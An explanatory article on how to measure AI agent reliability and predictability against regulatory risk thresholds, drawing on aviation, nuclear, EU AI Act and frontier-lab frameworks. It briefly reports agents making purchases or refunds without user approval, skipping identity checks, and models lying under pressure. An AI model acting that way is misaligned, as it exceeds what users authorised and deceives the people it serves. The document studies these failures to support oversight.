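# Measuring Unreliability and Unpredictability in AI Systems for Regulatory Thresholds

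## What do reliability, predictability and risk thresholds mean?

Engineers and regulators judge whether a machine is fit for use partly by its reliability and predictability. Reliability is how dependably a system performs its intended function over repeated use under stated conditions. Predictability is how well someone can tell in advance whether the system's outcome will be correct or safe. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical limits on failure for decades. The practice is newer for artificial intelligence (AI), and AI systems are harder to assess because the same program may explain a fare rule to one customer and transfer money for the next.

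A regulator who wants to permit or forbid an AI system based on its risk needs a way to measure the system's behaviour, a limit on what is acceptable, and a rule for comparing the two. Military planners faced this problem early. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) asked how predictable an AI weapon should be in a given use, and how to assure that it meets such a threshold. The same questions apply to more ordinary AI systems.

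In a hypothetical case, an airline is choosing between two AI customer-service agents, A and B. An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself, here looking up bookings and issuing refunds. Both agents succeed on 80% of tasks. A always solves the same 80% and fails the rest, while B has an 80% chance of success on every task. The law in this example allows at most one serious unauthorised transaction per 10,000 tasks, meaning a consequential payment, refund or cancellation that the customer never approved. Such failures do happen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a purchase that OpenAI's agent Operator made without the user's confirmation.

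### Two agents with the same score

Average accuracy, the share of tasks that a system completes correctly, is 80% for both agents. Most tests of agents report this figure, usually from a single run. Average accuracy is of little use to the airline's regulator, who needs to know what kinds of failures occur. In 10,000 tasks each agent fails about 2,000 times, and the law allows only one serious unauthorised transaction. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of two file-management agents that are both 80% accurate, one of which occasionally misnames a folder while the other permanently deletes shared documents.

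The 2,000 may not include every breach. An agent can change a booking correctly but skip the identity check, and a test based only on the final booking will count this as a success.

A and B have the same average success rate, but they differ when a task is repeated. If each agent attempts a randomly chosen task five times, A has an 80% chance of succeeding every time, because it always solves some tasks and never solves the others. B's chance is 0.8^5, or about 33%. This is a difference in consistency, the degree to which repeated runs of the same task give the same outcome. Reliability also depends on robustness, the degree to which performance survives changes in wording, tools or environment. The description of A and B doesn't cover robustness, and either agent might fail when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

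Predictability depends on what someone can know before the task begins. Suppose A fails on every booking that involves two currencies and on no others. Anyone who has noticed this can predict all of A's results, so the airline can send two-currency requests to its staff and let A handle the rest without error. B's failures follow no such rule, so the airline must either check everything or accept one failure in five. Rabanser and colleagues draw the same contrast between two agents with 60% success rates, and judge the one that always succeeds on the same tasks far easier to manage.

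Rabanser and colleagues treat predictability as one component of reliability, while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separates the two in its work on autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) ties reliability to how often a system fails, and predictability to how it will perform in a particular circumstance. This distinction is useful to regulators because the remedies differ. A system that fails too often needs repair, but if its failures are foreseeable, it may only need a narrower range of tasks. The ICRC observes that limits on the task, the environment and the duration of use make an autonomous system's consequences easier to foresee.

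Consistency alone does not make an agent predictable, so A's advantage is conditional. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems that all perform at 62.5% on average. For some, the bad journeys coincide closely with winding roads or with fog. For two, the bad journeys are scattered, and a simple formula using both features would predict them poorly. If A's failures were scattered like this, it would still fail the same tasks every time, but its result on a new task would be hard to predict. Predictability therefore depends on the forecaster's information and methods as well as on the system, and the paper's formal measure accounts for both.

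Predictability also depends on whether the forecast covers one request or many. Nobody can predict whether B will solve the next request, but if its failures are independent of one another, it will very probably solve between 7,900 and 8,100 of 10,000 requests. A's total depends on what customers ask. If two-currency bookings rose from a fifth of requests to two fifths over the summer, A's success rate would drop to 60% while B's stayed at 80%. An airline that mainly wants to know how many staff to keep on hand might reasonably prefer B.

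A predictable system is not necessarily a good one. An agent that fails every task is perfectly predictable, which is why *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends balancing predictability with performance rather than treating predictability as a goal by itself. Conversely, an agent with a 95% chance of success on every task is better than A on average, but nobody can tell in advance which tasks it will fail.

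These concerns seem likely to persist as agents become more capable. Rabanser and colleagues grant that an agent with 100% accuracy would also be consistent and predictable, but they reply that current agents are far from that point on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder tests as abilities grow. A limit of one in 10,000 strengthens their argument, because an agent with 99.9% accuracy would still fail ten times in 10,000 tasks, and any of those failures could be serious.

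### Chance, ignorance and the numbers that describe them

Uncertainty about B's next result is aleatoric, which means it comes from chance in the process and would remain even with a perfect model of that process. Someone who knew everything about B could still only put its chance of success at 80%. A newcomer would also give A an 80% chance, but this uncertainty is epistemic, which means it comes from lack of knowledge and more evidence could reduce it. After seeing enough two-currency bookings, the newcomer would change the estimate to 0% for those tasks and 100% for the others.

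The Brier score turns this into numbers. It is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, and lower is better. A forecaster who gives every task an 80% chance is off by 0.2 when the agent succeeds and by 0.8 when it fails, so the score is

0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16

for either agent. Once the forecaster has learned A's pattern, the score for A falls to 0. For B it stays at 0.16, and no amount of study will bring it lower. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* makes the same calculation for a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, where even the best possible forecast scores 0.21.

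Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. When an agent reports 80% confidence, it should be right about 80% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues imagine a coding agent that reports 90% confidence but is right 55% of the time. A company that let this agent block software changes automatically would have stalled dozens of sound ones. Good calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gives every task an 80% chance of success is perfectly calibrated for both A and B but doesn't help the airline decide which requests to check.

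The regulator also has epistemic uncertainty about the rate of serious failures itself. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence bound, a limit computed from data by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repetitions, such as 95%. Suppose an agent completes 300 test tasks without a serious unauthorised transaction. If its true rate of such transactions were 1%, it would complete 300 tasks without one only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1%, a hundred times the legal limit. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the agent's later work, which the 300 results cannot confirm.

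### Risk and three kinds of threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity, so a failure rate alone doesn't measure risk. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) defines the risk of an agent's violations this way, as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. Suppose a serious unauthorised transaction costs a customer $2,000 and happens once in 10,000 tasks, while a wrong booking fee costs $5 and happens once in 100. The unauthorised transaction is a hundred times rarer, but it carries four times the risk, because its expected cost is 20 cents per task and the wrong fee's is 5 cents. Such averages need care because, as Pan and colleagues note, most agent failures are harmless and a few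 are catastrophic.

A risk threshold is a limit on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm that will be accepted. US aviation guidance, for instance, sets a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. The limit on A and B is a simplified risk threshold, because it caps the likelihood of an event but describes its severity only as "serious". Koessler and colleagues allow for limits on potentially harmful events as well as on harm itself. They note that the likelihood of such an event is usually easier to estimate, but the limit is harder to set because someone must still work out how much harm the event tends to do.

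A capability threshold, which is less directly tied to harm, is a level of model ability at which further safety measures are required. These thresholds are used because dangerous uses draw on the same abilities as good ones. For example, a model that helps scientists develop medicines might also help terrorists develop toxins. Testers can measure ability fairly directly, but ability leads to harm only if someone has access to the model, wants to misuse it and gets past society's defences. Testing the model doesn't measure any of these conditions.

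The compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties or scrutiny apply, is the threshold least directly tied to harm. It is measured in floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic, and the European Union's AI Act uses a figure of 10²⁵. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage, but computation is an imperfect proxy for capability, and capability is an imperfect proxy for harm. However, a developer can count the operations easily and can forecast them before training is complete.

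The closer a threshold is to measuring harm, the harder it is to apply. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than compute or capability thresholds but less dependable in practice, because there is little data on past incidents and why AI systems fail is poorly understood. They also worry that a firm risk limit could lead companies to produce low estimates. However, a company that sets capability thresholds without estimating risk may tolerate far more danger from one capability than from another. They recommend using compute as a first filter, using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on capability until risk estimates improve.

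That advice concerns large-scale harm and the most advanced general-purpose models, and it applies poorly to the airline. A and B could be the same language model with different software around it. They would then have the same training compute and the same results on tests of the model's abilities, so both would fall on the same side of any compute or capability threshold. If B moved money without approval ten times as often as A, only a limit on how often that happens, or on the harm from it, would distinguish them.

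### From behaviour to a verdict

Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions (the users, inputs, tools and environment the claim covers) and documented evidence. Standard risk management, as Koessler and colleagues describe it, adds an estimate of risk and a comparison with the limit. Together, these give four steps for any threshold, each of which involves uncertainty: defining the failure, measuring its rate, estimating the harm and applying a decision rule.

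Whether a system meets a threshold can depend on how failure is defined. It may be unclear, for example, whether a transaction is unauthorised if the agent refunds the right amount to an old card, or skips the identity check for a caller who turns out to be the account holder. Suppose the airline's records for 20,000 tasks contain one clear case and two disputed ones. The rate is 0.5 per 10,000 without the disputed cases, which is within the limit, and 1.5 with them, which is above it. More testing would not resolve this, because the doubt is about what "unauthorised" means.

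Calculating the failure rate requires knowing the exposure, which is the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Two complaints in a month come to 4 per 10,000 tasks if the agent handled 5,000, and 0.4 per 10,000 if it handled 50,000. Pan and colleagues complain that records of AI failures rarely include this denominator. Reliability also depends on operating conditions. Engineers classically define it as the probability of operation without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet transfer to agents, because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list. A change to the prompt, the model or a tool can also invalidate what the airline measured the week before.

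At the third step, the regulator must estimate how much harm the failures cause. The same unauthorised refund may only inconvenience one customer but cause another to miss a rent payment. Because there are few past cases, the estimate will rest largely on expert judgement.

The decision rule must cover cases where the evidence is inconclusive, which requires the regulator to weigh the harm of approving a dangerous agent against the loss from refusing a safe one. For example, the earlier agent had no serious failures in 300 test tasks. Its observed rate of serious failures is therefore zero, which is below the limit, but the 95% upper bound is about 1%, far above the limit. The regulator would approve the agent if the rule compared the observed rate with the limit, but refuse it if the rule used the upper bound.

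## What thresholds do laws and safety frameworks use now?

Aviation and nuclear regulators have figures for how often a dangerous failure may happen, and people who propose limits for AI often start from these figures. Laws on AI mostly use words such as "acceptable" and "appropriate", or set thresholds based on the computation used to train a model. AI developers have also written their own thresholds, most of which describe what a model can do.

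### One in a billion flight-hours

In guidance issued in August 2024, *AC 25.1309-1B*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sorts aircraft system failures by severity and allows worse failures less often. A "major" failure, which may distress or injure passengers, is allowed about once in 100,000 flight-hours. A "hazardous" failure, which could kill or badly injure a few people, is allowed about once in 10 million, and a "catastrophic" failure, which would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, about once in a billion. Failures with no effect on safety have no limit. The law on the airline's agents is cruder, since it treats a $200 refund and a $20,000 one alike if both are "serious".

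The one-in-a-billion limit is a share of a larger limit. The International Federation of Airworthiness starts from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. It assumes that about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, so each is allowed a hundredth of the total. The airline could divide its own limit in the same way. If its engineers found 20 ways for an agent to move money without approval, such as duplicating a refund or mistaking one customer for another, each would be allowed at most once in 200,000 tasks. Giving the agent a new tool would add new ways to fail, so every share would shrink.

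Engineers calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts and the ways failures can combine, rather than flying the aircraft for a billion hours before the FAA approves it. If each of two independent pumps fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Multiplying the rates only works if the failures are independent. The FAA treats any failures that the manufacturer cannot show to be independent as a single failure, and a single failure must not be catastrophic. The airline would have the same problem if it had a second copy of B approve the first copy's refunds. A message that misled one copy would probably mislead the other, so multiplying the two failure rates would give far too low a figure.

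The binding rule requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the FAA offers one in a billion as a guideline for showing this. A calculated rate up to three times higher can still count. Meeting the figure is evidence in a design's favour, but the FAA generally doesn't accept a calculation alone, because the analysis is uncertain. Since it began assigning such numbers in 1982, the agency has meant them to supplement engineering judgement.

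### Nuclear power and "as low as reasonably practicable"

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses two figures for the chance per year that an accident will kill a given person. In its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, ONR regards a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable. Below 1 in a million, its inspectors stop seeking improvements, provided the estimate is credible. Koessler and colleagues quote both figures per plant-year, but the figures apply to one person's risk of death in a year. For accidents that kill 100 or more people, the figures are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year.

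A risk between the two figures is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which Britain's Health and Safety Executive wrote for sites with major accident hazards, traces this scheme to a 1992 document on nuclear power. ALARP is shorthand for employers' duty under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Since a 1949 case about a coal mine, British courts have taken this phrase to mean that an employer must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

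Suppose the airline's agent makes one serious unauthorised transaction in 20,000 tasks, which is half the legal limit, and each such transaction costs a customer $2,000. The expected loss is 10 cents per task. A confirmation screen that prevented half of these transactions would save 5 cents per task. Under a plain limit, the airline could ignore the screen because it already complies. Under ALARP, it would have to add the screen if it cost 1 cent per task, and could surely refuse if it cost $5. If the screen cost 10 cents, twice its benefit, the airline and its regulator could reasonably disagree about whether it was required.

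UK nuclear safety law requires operators to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) states that its numerical framework has no legal status. Inspectors use the figures to help decide where to spend their time and when to consider enforcement. An old plant with a risk above 1 in 10,000 may keep running if the operator can show that no further reduction is reasonably practicable in the short term, although ONR would also want a plan to bring the risk down. To make the figures' status clearer, ONR (2026) proposed renaming them from "numerical targets" to "risk indicators". It set 18 September as the end of the consultation and expected to publish the final version in December (*Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026).

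ONR compares these figures with a best estimate of the risk rather than a pessimistic one. Used alone, this comparison would favour the agent with no serious failures in 300 test tasks, because its observed failure rate is zero. But ONR also expects operators to offset uncertainty with conservative assumptions in the safety case, the structured, evidence-based argument that an installation is safe. Where the risk is poorly understood, inspectors may focus on how much harm the installation could do. An AI regulator who adopted the two figures without these precautions would have a much weaker system.

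ONR also does not let an operator justify a period of heightened risk solely by averaging it over a longer time. This matters for software that changes often. Suppose the airline's agent handles a million tasks in a year and makes 50 serious unauthorised transactions. That is 0.5 per 10,000, which is within the limit. But if 40 of them happened in one week of 20,000 tasks after a faulty update, the rate that week was 20 per 10,000, or 20 times the limit.

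The main complaint about rules like ALARP is that nobody knows when they have done enough. In July 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed removing a similar rule, which requires radiation doses to be "as low as reasonably achievable", and relying on fixed dose limits instead. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the commission believes the rule has led to subjective enforcement and spending without meaningful safety benefits. However, fixed limits are more practical for radiation than for AI agents, because a worker can wear a device that measures the dose. The airline can only estimate its agent's rate of rare failures, and a fixed limit would give it no reason to improve once the estimate met the limit.

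### Safety integrity levels, and why software is different

Papers on AI often quote the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Each level is a target for how dependably the system must perform one safety function. The standard has separate scales for functions that are rarely needed and for those in frequent or continuous use.

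| Level | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose a level by working backwards from the acceptable risk. Suppose the pressure surges once in 10 years, and the owner will accept a burst tank no more than once in 20,000 years. The valve must then fail no more than once in 2,000 surges, which falls within SIL 3.

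People can easily misquote these levels by using a number from the wrong scale. The airline's limit of 1 in 10,000 matches SIL 3 only on the scale for functions needed at most once a year, but the agent works all day. If it handled 10,000 tasks a day and made one serious unauthorised transaction a day, its rate would be about 0.04 per hour, some 4,000 times too high even for SIL 1. The numbers are targets for the whole safety function, not failure rates for software, and the calculations engineers use to check them cover random hardware failures, such as a worn relay.

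Software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake causes the same failure whenever the same circumstances arise, so the failure rate depends on how often users meet those circumstances. IEC 61508 therefore focuses on how engineers develop software. It recommends techniques such as design reviews, coding rules and testing, and does so more strongly at higher safety integrity levels.

The FAA takes a similar approach to complex aircraft systems. Manufacturers can test a simple system exhaustively, but for a complex one they may be unable to identify all its possible states, or the number of tests may be impractical. They may then rely on "development assurance", planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The worse the potential effects of a malfunction, the more rigorous this work must be.

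This kind of evidence is indirect because it shows that engineers looked for mistakes in an orderly way, not how often the software will fail. It also works best when engineers can trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it, but a language model has no line of code for "never move money without approval". Its behaviour comes from billions of numbers learned from data. The airline could partly solve this by placing an ordinary program between the agent and the payment system to reject any refund that the customer has not confirmed. Engineers could develop and check that program by the usual methods. But it would not help a customer who confirmed a refund that the agent had described wrongly.

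### The EU AI Act

Many duties in the EU's AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, credit scoring and border control, must meet requirements on risk and performance. An airline's booking agent would probably not count as high-risk. Article 9(5), which Koessler and colleagues quote, requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", but it does not specify an acceptable level.

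Article 15 similarly requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and consistent performance throughout the system's life, without setting a figure for any of them. The provider must, however, state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 9(8) goes a little further by requiring the provider to test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose.

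Together, these articles require a numerical threshold but let the provider choose the number. If two companies sell tools that screen job applicants, one might set its threshold at 90% accuracy and the other at 97%, and each could argue that its figure was appropriate. They must set their thresholds before seeing the test results, which prevents them from picking a figure their tool has already passed but doesn't assure applicants that the two tools are equally reliable.

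In *Inside the Black Box* (Institute for the Future of Work, 2025), Professor Moore, who represents European trade unions on the committee that drafts standards for the Act, asks how much uncertainty it should tolerate. She argues that nobody can quantify risk when the hazards are unpredictable and arise in unknown environments. She also cites Andrej Savin's view that EU policymakers leave the law ambiguous as a strategy and pass the uncertainty on to companies. Her point about quantification seems too strong for a system with a narrow purpose. The maker of a screening tool can count its errors on past applications, even if this gives little information about hazards nobody has thought of. Her point is more convincing for an agent that can use any website.

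Harmonised standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail, and a provider that follows one will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The committee was still drafting them in November 2025, when IFOW published Moore's article. Later that month, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties, partly because companies would otherwise have had to comply before the standards were ready. In 2026, the EU delayed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so providers of high-risk systems do not yet have to comply with Articles 9 and 15.

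The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these do include a numerical threshold. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and so to pose systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, regardless of how often the model fails. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

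In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that describes how providers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to define "risk tiers" for each systemic risk and to decide in advance which tiers are acceptable. They must define the tiers by a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of risk or the model's "propensities", meaning what it tends to do. Propensities are the closest thing in the Code to reliability. A developer could, for instance, define a tier partly by how often a model takes actions that its user has forbidden.

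The Code also requires a safety margin between the model's assessed risk and the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. Suppose a company's unacceptable tier begins when a model can complete 60% of a set of cyberattack exercises, and its latest model completes 50%. The company must allow for the chance that its testers missed some of the model's ability, that later improvements will raise the score, or that users will get around the safeguards. If these could plausibly add 15 points, the model is too close to the unacceptable tier. The Code does not set the size of the margin, so a company that expected only 5 points could release the same model.

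One reason for this caution about numbers is that a general-purpose model's operating conditions are hard to state. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that existing standards for AI risk mainly address narrow systems. With general-purpose models, capabilities depend on the prompt, tools and surrounding software, and methods for anticipating misuse are immature.

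### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. They must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations.

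SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Unauthorised transactions of $2,000 each would reach that sum only if 500,000 of them belonged to a single incident. The law covers any "foreseeable and material" risk of this kind but does not set a probability at which the risk becomes unacceptable, so large developers choose their own thresholds. However, a developer that does not follow its published framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

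### What developers count as too dangerous

Many of these company thresholds predate the state laws. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Koessler and colleagues report that the commitments allowed companies to base the thresholds on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the context of use. Most companies that have since set thresholds based them on capabilities.

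*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the frameworks' thresholds for cyberattacks as of January 2026. OpenAI rated a model "High" if, for example, it could automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A "Critical" model could, among other things, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one. Anthropic's version at the time mentioned the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, but the company replaced that version in February 2026. Google DeepMind's threshold came closest to a risk threshold because it referred to additional expected harm "at severe scale", but it did not quantify "severe".

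Because the companies describe ability in different terms, they could classify the same model differently. Microsoft's "High" level covered models that meaningfully help a person of low or medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks, whereas OpenAI's emphasised automation. A model that coached a novice well but could not run an attack by itself might cross Microsoft's threshold but not OpenAI's. None of the capability thresholds that Jackson and colleagues tabulated included a probability of harm or a rate of failure. Magic, a company that makes AI coding tools, had the most numerical of these thresholds. One of its tests was whether a model would cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, to a tenth.

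Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative and allow for uncertainty, so that developers can tell when they are approaching one. A figure like Magic's is clearer than "meaningful" help, but someone must still estimate what an attack costs with and without the model, and a factor of eight would be hard to distinguish from a factor of ten.

Some of these frameworks do mention reliability, but as a source of danger. Meta's thresholds included the ability to "reliably" find and exploit security flaws in real software. A model that succeeds at this nine times in ten is more dangerous than one that succeeds once in ten, so greater reliability would call for more safeguards. The airline's regulator has the opposite concern, that an agent is not reliable enough at its legitimate work, so a single figure for a model's reliability could not serve both purposes.

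A few company rules set numerical limits on unwanted behaviour by general-purpose models. Under the framework that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published in August 2025, a model could be released if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. Its rate of lying also had to be below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Jackson and colleagues found that xAI had not yet set a threshold for cyberattacks and relied on a basic policy of refusing requests for help with them.

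xAI's limit of 1 in 20 is 500 times the airline's, but the two are not directly comparable because the airline's covers all of an agent's ordinary work, while xAI's covers only requests that the model ought to refuse. If one request in 10,000 were of that kind, a model that answered 1 in 20 of them would do so once in 200,000 requests overall, but the rate would rise to once in every 20 if attackers sent only such requests.

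## How is the reliability of an AI system measured?

Two AI agents that both succeed 80% of the time can differ in how consistently they handle each task, but running each test task only once won't show the difference. Researchers therefore run each task several times and look at how the results vary. Some also reword the requests, make the agent's tools fail, ask the agent how confident it is, and check whether it followed the rules.

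### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k runs of a task, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds in all k. If p is the agent's chance of success on a task and the runs are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

and the score for a whole test is the average over its tasks. With five runs, the two agents score as follows.

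| Agent | Accuracy in one run | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.9997 | 0.33 |

B looks almost perfect on pass@5 and poor on pass^5. Which figure matters depends on whether someone can check the attempts before they take effect. Pass@5 suits a programmer who asks for five versions of a function and keeps the one that works. Pass^5 is more relevant to an airline's customers, because the airline cannot issue five refunds and then choose the correct one. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting success in all of k runs, because average accuracy describes capability rather than dependable performance over repeated use.

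With only a few runs, raising the observed success rate to the power k gives a pass^k that is too high on average, because the success rate is itself an estimate. For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs of a task, cubing 0.8 gives a pass^3 of 0.51. Counting groups of runs gives a better estimate. There are ten ways to choose three runs out of five, and only four of them contain no failure, so the estimate is 0.40.

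The success rate that testers choose can also change which model looks better. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured in the time they take a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five. Both come from a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. A simple version is

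odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a b of 1. Its odds reach 4 to 1, or 80%, at 15 minutes. If another model has a 50% horizon of only 40 minutes but a b of 2, its 80% horizon is 20 minutes. The first model is ahead at 50% and behind at 80%.

Neither horizon would help the airline's regulator much. The first model's curve reaches 99% success at 36 seconds and 99.99% at about a third of a second, and nobody has test tasks that short. A horizon also doesn't distinguish A's kind of failure from B's. A model that succeeds on half of all hour-long tasks might always solve the same half, or it might have an even chance on each.

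### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt to measure reliability. They tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between March 2024 and May 2026, and scored them from 0 to 1 on twelve metrics, where higher is better.

Rabanser and colleagues used two sets of tasks. The first was 165 questions from GAIA, a larger test that requires an agent to search the web, read files and combine what it finds. People typically score above 90% on GAIA. The second set came from τ-bench ("tau-bench"), which simulates customer service. An agent talks to a simulated airline customer and changes bookings or issues refunds in a database, much as A and B do. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining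 26.

They planned to run every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, they set the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. Results still varied, because tiny rounding differences in a model's arithmetic depend on things like how busy the server is. They then tested the agents with five rewordings of each task, with tool failures, and with changed data formats.

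### Consistency

Outcome consistency is the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if every run had the same result, including if every run failed, and 0 if the runs split evenly. A scores 1 on every task. B's true score is (2 × 0.8 − 1)², or 0.36.

However, testers see only a few runs, which often agree by luck. B succeeds in all five runs on about a third of tasks, and each of those tasks scores 1. With five runs, the expected score is too high by 4p(1 − p)/5. For B this is 0.128, so B would score about 0.49 on average. An agent with an even chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.20. A's score stays at 1, so the error raises the scores of the least consistent agents the most.

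Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the study's scores, says the formula is meant to describe the runs that took place rather than to estimate how the agent would behave in others. A regulator wants that estimate and can calculate it from the published score. For K runs per task, the corrected score is (K × score − 1)/(K − 1), which turns B's 0.488 back into 0.36.

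The formula has already changed once. Princeton University's *Methodology* page gives an earlier version that combined two ways of calculating variance, so any task with mixed results scored 0, whether the agent had succeeded in three of its five runs or four. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final paper corrects it. A company that passed or failed a legal threshold under the old formula might have had a different result under the new one, without any change to its agent.

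The number of runs matters for the same reason, and the published airline scores appear to come from three runs per task rather than five. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports an accuracy of 79.5% for this OpenAI model. That matches 62 successes in 78 runs, or three runs of each of 26 tasks. Five runs per task would make 130 runs, and no whole number of successes in 130 gives 79.5%. The model's outcome consistency of 0.829 also fits three runs per task, with 21 tasks having the same result every time and five having mixed results. B would average about 0.57 with three runs, so GPT-5.5 falls between B and A.

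Outcome consistency also makes it possible to separate systematic failures from random ones. For a single task, the failure rate can be written as

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term is the variance between runs, which is the random part of the failure rate, and the term before it is the systematic part. A's failure rate of 0.20 is entirely systematic, while B's is 0.04 systematic and 0.16 random. For a whole test, the random part is a quarter of the gap between the corrected outcome consistency and 1. GPT-5.5 failed 20.5% of its airline runs. By this calculation, about 6 of those percentage points are random and 14 are systematic, although five mixed tasks are weak evidence for an exact split.

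Recurring failures and random failures have different remedies. If B drafted its answer five times and acted only on the majority answer, it would be right about 94% of the time. A would still be right 80% of the time, because it would make the same mistake in every draft. Voting would help GPT-5.5 less than B, since most of GPT-5.5's failures seem to recur.

An agent can also reach the same result through different sequences of actions. Rabanser and colleagues compare the actions in successful runs in two ways, by how often each kind of action occurs and by the order of the actions. Suppose the airline's agent finds a booking, checks the customer's identity and issues a refund in one run, but issues the refund before checking identity in another. The bookings end up identical, but the second run doesn't protect the customer because the identity check comes too late. The frequency score is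 1 because both runs contain the same actions. The order score is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33, because turning one sequence into the other means changing two of the three steps.

Another score measures how consistently an agent uses resources such as time and money. The score is e^(−x), where x is the average, across resources, of the standard deviation divided by the mean. If an agent's cost per task averages 10 cents with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the score for cost alone is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. This consistency matters for budgeting but has little to do with customer safety.

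Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency remained modest even in the newest models. Agents usually chose similar actions from run to run but varied their order. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.82 on GAIA for consistency in its choice of actions and 0.61 for consistency in their order, according to Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google's models.

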